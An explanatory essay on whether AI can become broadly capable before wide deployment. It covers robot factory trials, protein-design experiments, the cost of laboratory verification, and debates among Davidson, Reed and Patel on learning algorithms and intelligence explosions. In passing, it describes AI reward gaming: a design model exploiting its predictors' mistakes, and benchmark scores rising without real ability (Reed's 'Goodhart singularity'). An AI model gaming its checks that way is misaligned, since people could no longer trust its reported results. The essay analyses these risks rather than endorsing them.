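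The company tested the model on more than 200 real tasks, such as tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the previous baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives some individual results:

| Task | Before | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
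| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Brushing rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

These gains don't show how much each kind of data contributed. To measure that, a developer would have to add real robot hours while keeping the model and the simulated practice the same. One hint comes from Gemini Robotics 2, an earlier release from July 2026, which could adapt to a new machine in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Much of its skill must have carried over from other robots, so a developer needn't collect a full set of data for every machine. But the model was still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks, which depend most on accurate contact.

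Google DeepMind also tried the new model outside its own laboratories. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One model followed the overall workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%.

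According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company did not disclose how many trials it ran, how long they lasted or how fast the line was moving. If the 96% success rate came from 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to over 99%, whereas 5,000 trials would almost certainly put it between 95% and 97%. What counts as an attempt also matters. If the 96% refers to single parts, a robot filling a container with 20 of them would make no mistakes only 44% of the time.

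This controlled trial, run by the developer and its partners on one kind of task, is good evidence that the skill works outside the laboratory. Broad deployment would show how often people have to step in over months of shifts, as grippers wear and parts arrive in the wrong bin.

### When the experiment is the verifier

A proof checker can apply the rules that define a correct proof. No equivalent program can determine whether a new protein will bind to a chosen target in a test tube, so the only reliable check is to run the experiment. Models can predict binding, but they make mistakes, and a design model trained against their predictions would learn to exploit those mistakes.

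Binding experiments meet some of the conditions for cheap verification. Success is easy to define, and a laboratory can start again with a fresh sample. But Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biological experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars and takes hours or, in many cases, days. By contrast, a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for very little money.

By comparison, DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero took 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. The same number of laboratory experiments at $200 each would cost more than $1 billion. If each step took a day, training would last 28 years. A laboratory therefore has to learn much more from each experiment, or use cheaper checks to decide which experiments are worth running.

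OpenAI's protein-design tests, published on 24 November 2026, used cheaper checks in this way. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins intended to bind to five targets. Specialised biology models then supplied amino-acid sequences for those shapes and helped choose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava made and tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets.

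The results varied widely by target. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successful designs for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. An average success rate therefore depends heavily on which targets a laboratory picks. This makes it hard to interpret the comparison with RFdiffusion in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). RFdiffusion is a specialised design model whose original paper reported a 19% success rate.

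A second round of experiments involved an easier problem, changing the sequences of proteins with known structures. GPT-6 models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new sequences bound. Of 272 redesigned pieces of therapeutic antibodies, 179 still bound. Starting close to a protein that already works evidently makes success much more likely.

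OpenAI also ran tests that a computer could score. On MotifBench, which asks for proteins built around a given structural feature, 43.7% of an internal model's designs succeeded, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. These scores measure whether a design passes checks by other software, so they can't replace the binding tests. Some of the benchmark results may also reflect what the models had memorised.

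The experiments show that a general-purpose model can do useful protein design before its release, but not that it can do so without physical data. The specialised models that helped with the first round belong to a field that depends on decades of laboratory measurements. For example, AlphaFold, the best-known program for predicting protein structures, learned from about 170,000 records in the public Protein Data Bank. Even a design that binds to its target is only at the beginning of drug development. Researchers still have to find out whether it binds to anything else, stays stable, has the intended effect and is safe.

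### Letting a model choose its experiments

OpenAI automated more of the process in its work with an earlier model. According to Kourabi and Patel, GPT-5 proposed changes to a laboratory procedure and used the results to decide what to try next, without human involvement. OpenAI set up basic robots to carry out the experiments. A model can improve a procedure this way without changing its weights, because it can read the earlier results before suggesting the next change.

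Kourabi and Patel describe a plan by Periodic Labs, a startup, to use experimental results as rewards in training. A model would first test its ideas in a series of increasingly accurate simulations, and only the best would go on to the company's physical laboratory. If this screening raised the share of successful experiments from 1% to 10%, the laboratory would need ten experiments for each success instead of 100. The results could also reveal where the simulations are wrong. Because this is a plan, it isn't evidence that such training makes a model better at science.

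Published papers often disagree even on basic measurements, and they don't always record all the experimental conditions. A company that runs its own experiments can control the inputs and trace a difference in results to a cause. Medra, another startup, plans to sell such data to AI developers from a biology laboratory with hundreds of robots. AI developers could then buy data from physical experiments much as they now buy practice environments.

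Automation can reduce labour and keep laboratory machines working overnight, but cells still need time to grow. Developers can get feedback sooner by scoring intermediate steps against a rubric, but they risk rewarding plausible steps that don't lead to a successful experiment.

### What still has to be measured

Simulation replaces a different part of the work in each field, and leaves different things to measure:

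| | What simulation can replace | What still needs measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Most practice at manoeuvres and dangerous encounters | How well the sensors work, how people react to the car, and how often it crashes |
| Robots | Many early attempts at a movement | Contact with real materials, and reliability over long shifts |
| Laboratories | Experiments on unpromising candidates | Whether the result holds in the physical sample, and later in living things |

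A developer can make many of these measurements on test tracks, in factory trials or through a contract laboratory. Rare failures are the main exception. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 picks has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of 10,000, but 1,000 robots each making 1,000 picks a day would encounter it about ten times daily.

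## Could AI become broadly capable before it is widely deployed?

In 1964 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects one to start in 2027 because of recent progress in automating AI research, according to jefftk's *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (2026). If so, AI companies could soon have systems far better than people at AI research while hospitals, law firms and factories are still using older ones. People disagree about whether the new systems could also do the work done in those places, or learn it within months.

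### Davidson: find the learning algorithm first

Tom Davidson of Forethought expects automated researchers to discover a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. AI companies would then use it to teach AI the rest of the economy's work, without collecting millions of examples of every job.

Davidson's argument depends on the difference between a trained model and the algorithm that trained it. AlphaZero's chess network couldn't play Go, but the algorithm that produced it could learn both games. Engineers designed the Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to process text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. His most striking example is human learning, which evolved for life on the savanna but also lets people learn string theory.

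He sees several routes to such an algorithm. Researchers could make training from scratch more efficient, though he isn't sure this would be enough, since language models now train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. They could also improve a model's learning within a single session, probably by letting it keep notes in an internal form richer than words. A model could generate extra practice from a little real data, or automated researchers could search for new approaches.

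Davidson guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion. He therefore argues that wide deployment can come later, though he still expects AI to need real-world data.

### Reed: where would the problems come from?

Reed thinks that nobody can get good at solving problems without a source of problems, and that for most work the only source is doing the work itself, which is slow and expensive. He asks how well AI would write code today if the internet had never existed. People would have had to produce the examples specially, which he guesses would have taken tens of billions of hours. Most other work already lacks a ready-made collection of examples. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", he writes, referring to a startup's second large round of investment.

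An isolated lab would also have to rely on tests it wrote itself. Reed calls the likely result a Goodhart singularity, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Scores would rise sharply, but the lab could not tell whether the abilities behind them had improved. On this view, a lab can only find out whether a model can run a restaurant by having it run one.

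Reed acknowledges that a lab could do without customers by building its own factories and hiring workers to wear cameras. But the lab would have to wait for the factories to be built, and its data would still come from the physical world.

### Patel: learning on the job

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel argued that labs have little reason to buy practice environments that teach models Excel if models will soon learn on the job. If they won't, he argued, AI that can do most human work isn't close. He took the purchases as a sign that the labs expect models to keep generalising poorly.

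That inference is weak because labs have products to sell in the meantime. Training that makes a model better at spreadsheets can pay for itself in months, even if a better way of learning arrives two years later. Patel accepts that teaching common tools once makes sense.

Patel's stronger argument is that most jobs require many small skills specific to one workplace. He describes a dinner where a biologist said she had recently been deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or just looked like them. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel agrees, but says the next small task would need another model, and perhaps so would a lab that prepares its slides differently. People are valuable because they don't need a special training programme for each part of the job.

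Patel therefore expects later progress to come from a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Many copies of a model would do different jobs and feed what they learned back into a shared model. In December 2025 he thought models might take another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do.

By June 2026, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he was describing how it might work. A model can already learn within a session by storing what it reads in working memory, but this takes a lot of space. For the open model Llama 3 70B, he calculates that each token adds 320 kilobytes, about 35 million times as much as the model's weights store for each token of pretraining. Ten million tokens of work would fill 3.2 terabytes, more than 20 times the size of the model, so the lessons have to move into the weights.

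One candidate is on-policy self-distillation. Say that a model has spent a week on a company's accounts:

1. A veteran copy keeps the whole week in its working memory. A fresh copy has the same weights but no memory of the week.
2. The fresh copy attempts an accounting task.
3. At each token, the training program compares the fresh copy's probabilities with the veteran's.
4. Training moves the fresh copy's probabilities towards the veteran's.

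Kleine Buening and colleagues made nearly the same comparison, but used a user's complaint instead of a week's experience. The method needs no verifier, and it provides a signal at every token instead of one pass or fail at the end. It works less well after the fresh copy makes a mistake, because the experienced copy is then judging steps it would never have reached. One proposed fix is to have the experienced copy rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards.

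Patel's more speculative idea is "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its workplace and practises there. EfficientZero did something similar with Atari games, which is how it learned them from only two hours of real play. A workplace is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and the simulated colleagues would behave as the model expects the real ones to. If it is wrong about what the finance director wants, it will practise the wrong thing. Dreaming could help a model learn much more from a few real examples, but it couldn't supply information that none of them contained.

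Patel imagines that by the end of 2027, a copy of an AI model might work alongside a user for a week and then get a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the shared model would absorb what the copy had learned. One judgement a week is a very weak check, since a satisfied user may have missed a mistake, such as an error in the accounts.

### Silver and Sutton: simulated experience or the real thing?

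Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predicted that AI agents would gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that they wanted agents to keep adapting for months or years and to use world models, simulations that predict the consequences of an action. Their proposal left open how much of the experience could be simulated, and the two have since come to disagree on that question.

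Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that its system will use no pretraining and no human data, and will learn "in a world built to teach it". Nvidia, which is helping to design the training system, describes a move beyond human data to models that learn "through simulation and experience". If this worked, a lab could do without both human data and deployment. But these are plans from a company and its backers, without results so far. The closest published experiment, the self-play pretraining by Cowsik and colleagues, used tiny models, and the researchers thought that facts about the world would have to come from contact with it.

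Sutton is much more doubtful about simulation. In August 2026 he called the industry's use of synthetic data "a big mistake", according to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data...*. He said that any simulation is "microscopic" compared with the world, and that nobody can have synthetic data for other people's minds. He also objected that somebody has to decide which data to generate, which brings back the human judgement that learning from experience was supposed to replace. Silver's system will face the same problem, because somebody has to design the world it learns in.

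This view rests on the "big world hypothesis", the idea that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which couldn't represent the best way of acting even with infinite data. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* summarises a talk on the hypothesis by Khurram Javed, who has since founded a company with Sutton. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed conclude that an agent has to keep updating its approximations. The hypothesis is a good reason to expect AI to go on learning after release, but it doesn't show that AI has to be widely deployed before it can match people, because people's brains are also far smaller than the world.

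### Can a lab develop the algorithm on digital tasks alone?

Davidson proposes testing whether a learning algorithm transfers to new kinds of task. Researchers would develop it on some digital tasks, such as code and mathematics, and see how quickly it learned very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or a government's antiquated computer system. If it learned slowly, they would change it and try again. An algorithm that could quickly learn such different digital tasks would probably also transfer to physical work. Evolution produced a learner that could do mathematics even without such a test.

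The lab could mistake luck for progress when it picks the highest-scoring of many algorithms. Suppose it tries 1,000 equally good algorithms, and chance typically moves each one's score by 2 points. The top scorer will appear to be about 6.5 points above average. The lab therefore needs fresh tasks for a final test, and it will have the fewest of the slow physical and social tasks that matter most here.

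Experience with existing algorithms is mixed. DeepSeek introduced GRPO for mathematics, and other researchers have since used it to train models for medicine and forecasting. But the forecasting researchers had to alter it, because the standard version made their model overconfident. Training on mathematics wouldn't have exposed this fault, because an answer there is either right or wrong. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, a 2025 essay, warns that outside well-studied benchmarks, it can take many tries to train an agent on a new problem, even in a fast simulator. In a clinical trial, collecting the data for one try can take months.

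Reed also appeals to evolution, but to make the opposite point. Evolution tested learners on a huge variety of real problems, and he doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell which of two algorithms was better at learning on the job without real jobs to try them on. This is a fair objection to Davidson's analogy. Human learning did transfer to tasks that evolution never selected for, but it developed among real weather, animals and rivals, so it isn't an example of transfer from a simplified world to the real one.

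Davidson's lab would still have a few real-world tasks for testing, and it could design virtual ones using the internet, paid experts and information from companies that already use AI. The information from those companies is deployment experience. His scenario needs some of it, but much less than Reed's or Patel's.

Learning algorithms seem to transfer much better than the models they produce, so the weak transfer measured in trained models isn't a strong objection to Davidson. His case is weaker on whether a lab could recognise the right algorithm, because the lab would have to judge algorithms on tasks with quick and reliable scores, while the right algorithm's main purpose would be to learn work that can't be scored quickly or reliably.

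### The lab as its own workplace

AI research is a special case because an AI company employs the people who do it. Davidson points out that if a model designs poor experiments, the company can study what went wrong and produce demonstrations, tests and environments to correct it. Reed accepts the exception for coding and for some marketing, communications and legal work, since AI companies do these for themselves. A company that uses a model this way still gathers deployment experience, but it doesn't need outsiders to adopt the model.

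But coding is only part of AI research. Reed told Transformer that the job also includes judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of lines of research, running computing clusters the size of small cities and producing the chips for them. Much of the knowledge is in individuals' heads, and some of it depends on studies nobody has done.

Davidson largely agrees, and thinks data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, though he is much more confident about what would happen after that. There is a great deal of code to learn from but much less material that shows good research judgement, so a lab might have to record its researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the job. Epoch AI's tests of new models on its own work are consistent with this difference, since the models did better at coding than at research.

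AI needn't match people at every part of research for an explosion to begin. Davidson dates the start from the point at which a company's AIs, working without people, would make as much progress as its people would without modern AI. The two would have different strengths, so together they might supply ten times as much research effort as people alone. If the pace of software progress rises with the square root of research effort, because computing power matters too, then it becomes

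10<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 3.2

times as fast. Davidson stresses that the numbers are very rough. If the combination supplied only three times the effort, progress would be about 1.7 times as fast.

Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could work out how to give machines that ability, when people have been trying for most of a century. But researchers can build a machine with an ability they lack, as DeepMind's did with AlphaGo Zero, which played Go better than any of them.

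A reader's comment on Davidson's essay objects more specifically that as a field changes, researchers have to keep revising their sense of which ideas are promising, from only a few examples. AI might therefore need human-level sample efficiency before an intelligence explosion could happen, in which case the explosion couldn't be what produces it. Davidson's partial answer is that people would at first keep doing the work for which there is little data. Research would continue, but only as fast as those people could make decisions.

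### When nobody has recorded the work

Suppose a lab does find an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do. Reed argues that even a learner many times better than today's can't make progress on a task if it has no relevant data. He doubts, for example, that any AI company has much data on which of several drone designs would help Ukraine's war effort most. He also doubts that a future Claude could design a better drone without advice from the front line or the chance to watch its first prototypes crash.

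This argument is strong against a system that knows every job before it is deployed, but weaker against one that learns jobs quickly once deployed. A new employee may also have no record of how previous employees did the work and gets that data by doing the job, as Davidson's efficient learner would. Davidson and Reed both think that AI will need contact with real work, but they disagree about how much and how long that will take.

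Reed's most ambitious argument concerns information that doesn't exist until someone acts. He attributes it to the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point earlier. Suppose a company wants to know how many people would pay $20 a month for a new scheduling app. Many potential customers have never thought about it. They form an answer when they see the app, compare it with what they use now and decide whether to pay. Reed argues that no simulator, however intelligent, can get this information from existing records. He compares the problem to playing the board game Twilight Imperium. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, and other players typically ruin it in the first five minutes of a 12-hour game.

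Simulated people are so far a poor substitute for real ones. *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* used Qwen3-8B to calculate how predictable different responses were. Responses from GPT-4o-mini, another company's model, fell in the same narrow, highly predictable range as Qwen's own. Real people's responses were harder to predict and spread over a much wider range. A lab that simulated a market with several different language models might therefore get very similar customers from each.

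Past behaviour does reveal something about future choices. Models have become better forecasters by training on old news, although they haven't reliably beaten betting markets, which combine the judgements of many people. Reed's argument shows that an AI, like a human entrepreneur, can't know whether people will buy something until it is offered for sale. But it doesn't follow that an AI would need more trials than a person, or that thousands of companies would have to adopt AI before it could run one of them well.

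Reed adds, crediting Herbie Bradley, that the arrival of AI may itself change which tasks people need done. A recording of an insurance office made before the office used AI would then be a poor guide to the work left afterwards, and a lab would have to deploy a model to find out what to teach it next.

### Two costs that Davidson concedes

Davidson thinks data problems would slow a software intelligence explosion in two ways. One comes from what he calls the human-quality ceiling, roughly the best training data a lab can easily get from people and the things they have made. Examples close to the ceiling include an expert's step-by-step demonstration of how to design an experiment and an environment in which a model has to rebuild a complicated program that people wrote.

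Below the ceiling, a lab can improve its data by hiring better experts or discarding poor examples. Above it, there is nobody to copy, so the model has to think for a long time to produce better demonstrations than any it has learned from. This uses computing power that the lab could have spent on something else. Davidson doesn't expect progress to stop there, because setting and checking a hard problem is easier than solving it. Experts already build tasks that they couldn't do themselves.

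The ceiling also raises doubts about forecasts. Each year, reaching a given level of ability takes less computing power. Forecasters often extend this trend and treat it as progress in algorithms, but Reed and Davidson both think that much of it may have come from better data. If so, and if better data becomes harder to get, forecasts based on the trend predict progress that is too fast. But Davidson notes that labs have been approaching the ceiling in many areas for some time. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

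The second problem, which he calls a paradigm tax, arises with techniques that no person has written about. Today's models can work with the Transformer because they were trained on millions of explanations, forum answers and programs that use it. If an AI invented a replacement, only a few AI-written reports would describe it. A model that learns inefficiently wouldn't master the new technique from so few reports, so AI could fall behind people at AI research just after making a major advance.

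The inventor could write a large and varied set of tutorials and exercises, but synthetic text tends to work best when mixed with human text, and there would be no human text to mix in. Davidson expects the tax to disappear as learning becomes more efficient. Eventually AI should have the advantage, because it could read everything about a new technique and practise it in thousands of copies at once. No person would have more than a few months' experience with the technique.

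### Would progress still accelerate?

Davidson claims that these obstacles would slow each step of an intelligence explosion, but that each step would still be shorter than the last. In his example, AI would take four months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman without the obstacles, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With them, the first step takes six months and the second takes a month and a half.

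The arithmetic is right for a handicap that multiplies every step by the same amount. Steps of 12, 6 and 3 months become 18, 9 and 4.5, and each is still half as long as the last. Other kinds of handicap behave differently:

| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Ten steps in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 24 |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 36 |
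| Every step takes 6 extra months | 18 | 12 | 9 | 7.5 | 84 |
| The multiplier starts at 1.5 and doubles each time | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 180 |

(All figures are in months, and the totals are rounded.)

In general, if step *k* would have taken *T<sub>k</sub>* months and the handicap multiplies it by *m<sub>k</sub>*, the next step is shorter only if

*m*<sub>*k*+1</sub> / *m<sub>k</sub>* < *T<sub>k</sub>* / *T*<sub>*k*+1</sub>

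So when the steps would have halved, the handicap can grow, as long as it less than doubles each time.

Davidson argues that the multiplier stays the same because no step above the ceiling can draw on a supply of better human data. That lack of data handicaps every step, but not necessarily equally. The handicap could grow if each new technique were further from anything people had written about, or shrink if models got better at learning from scarce material. He expects improvements in learning to have the larger effect, and would be surprised if the two sources of delay together more than doubled the length of the explosion.

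The third row of the table is closer to Reed's view. If every step needs months of new recordings or the results of a physical experiment, faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait. Progress still speeds up at first, but no step can take less than six months, so ten steps take seven years instead of two. Davidson's conclusion is therefore most secure for the parts of AI research that need nothing from outside the data centre.

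It also assumes that the steps would have been getting shorter in the first place. Models of the explosion often express this with a number *r*, the number of times that software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. If more efficient software means proportionally more automated research, each doubling takes

2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

times as long as the one before. With *r* at 1.6, that is 0.77, so progress accelerates. But some new algorithms only show their value in larger training runs. Davidson says that if computing power stayed fixed, progress might be half as fast, which would halve *r*. At 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, and progress slows down. He regards this as a shortage of computing power and not of data, but accepts that it could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion. His defence against the data objection can thus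 succeed even if the explosion never happens.

### How quickly could a lab collect the data afterwards?

For the final stage, Davidson imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months. He says this would yield 300 years of experience, which is about right, since 4,000 months is 333 years of employment. At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 690,000 hours of recordings per job.

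That would be far more than any person needs to learn a job, but it is a lot to process. An hour of video is about a million tokens, according to a footnote by Patel, so the recordings for one job would come to about 690 billion tokens. Recordings for 1,000 kinds of job would total about 690 trillion, nearly 50 times the text that DeepSeek used for the base model behind R1. A learner as efficient as a person could learn from a small fraction of this. Today's methods would struggle with the recordings, partly because they are so unstructured. Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs warned Transformer that a company that scales up too quickly will "just produce slop".

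Covering those 1,000 jobs would also require a million willing people. Meta's employees petitioned against a programme that recorded much less, and few workers are likely to be eager to train their replacements. Skills specific to one position would take even longer to learn, because AI would have to shadow the only person who has them.

Employers may refuse too. A company's private knowledge often keeps it ahead, and Davidson notes that AI companies now attract business customers by promising never to train on their data. He expects AI companies to change this by offering more than the knowledge is worth to its owner, perhaps in shares. But he also gives an example of how such deals could fail. Three firms make everything that goes into a sandwich, and each earns $1 a year. If all three sell their knowledge to an AI company, the industry will earn $9. If only two sell, it will earn $5, but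 the third firm can take $4 of that because its knowledge is so scarce. That leaves the two sellers at most $1 between them, less than the $2 they earned before. If all three sell and share the $9 equally, each gets $3, but any one of them could have had $4 by being the only one to refuse.

Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is. He puts more weight on exclusive deals, in which a company's data trains an AI that works only for that company. Such a deal would protect the company's advantage, though AI would learn more slowly than if many companies pooled their records. He thinks that in a competitive industry, one company's success with such a deal would force the others to follow. The pressure would be weaker in a public hospital or a government department. Companies already sell some records, but many of the known sales involve small or bankrupt firms, which have less to protect.

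Reed expects many small delays. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, narrated their work and answered an AI's questions, researchers would need months of recordings to begin. He expects the first attempt to fail and researchers to need more time to learn how to use the data. He thinks such problems could add several years. These delays would be much less serious for a learner that could ask a sensible question and remember the answer, so the disagreement is largely about how good the learning algorithm would be.

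Some gaps would remain even with willing workers and an excellent learner. None of the 1,000 people would be on camera for more than four months, so the recordings would not show a year-long lawsuit from start to finish or a building from its design to its first roof leak. An event that happens independently about once in 1,000 years of work would have only a 28% chance of appearing.

Many rare events affect many workers at once. Recordings of 1,000 bank employees during four quiet months would contain no bank run, and recording 10,000 employees over the same months wouldn't help. A lab could use accounts of past crises to simulate one, as people do when they train for emergencies, but it would then be relying on the simulation where mistakes do the most damage.
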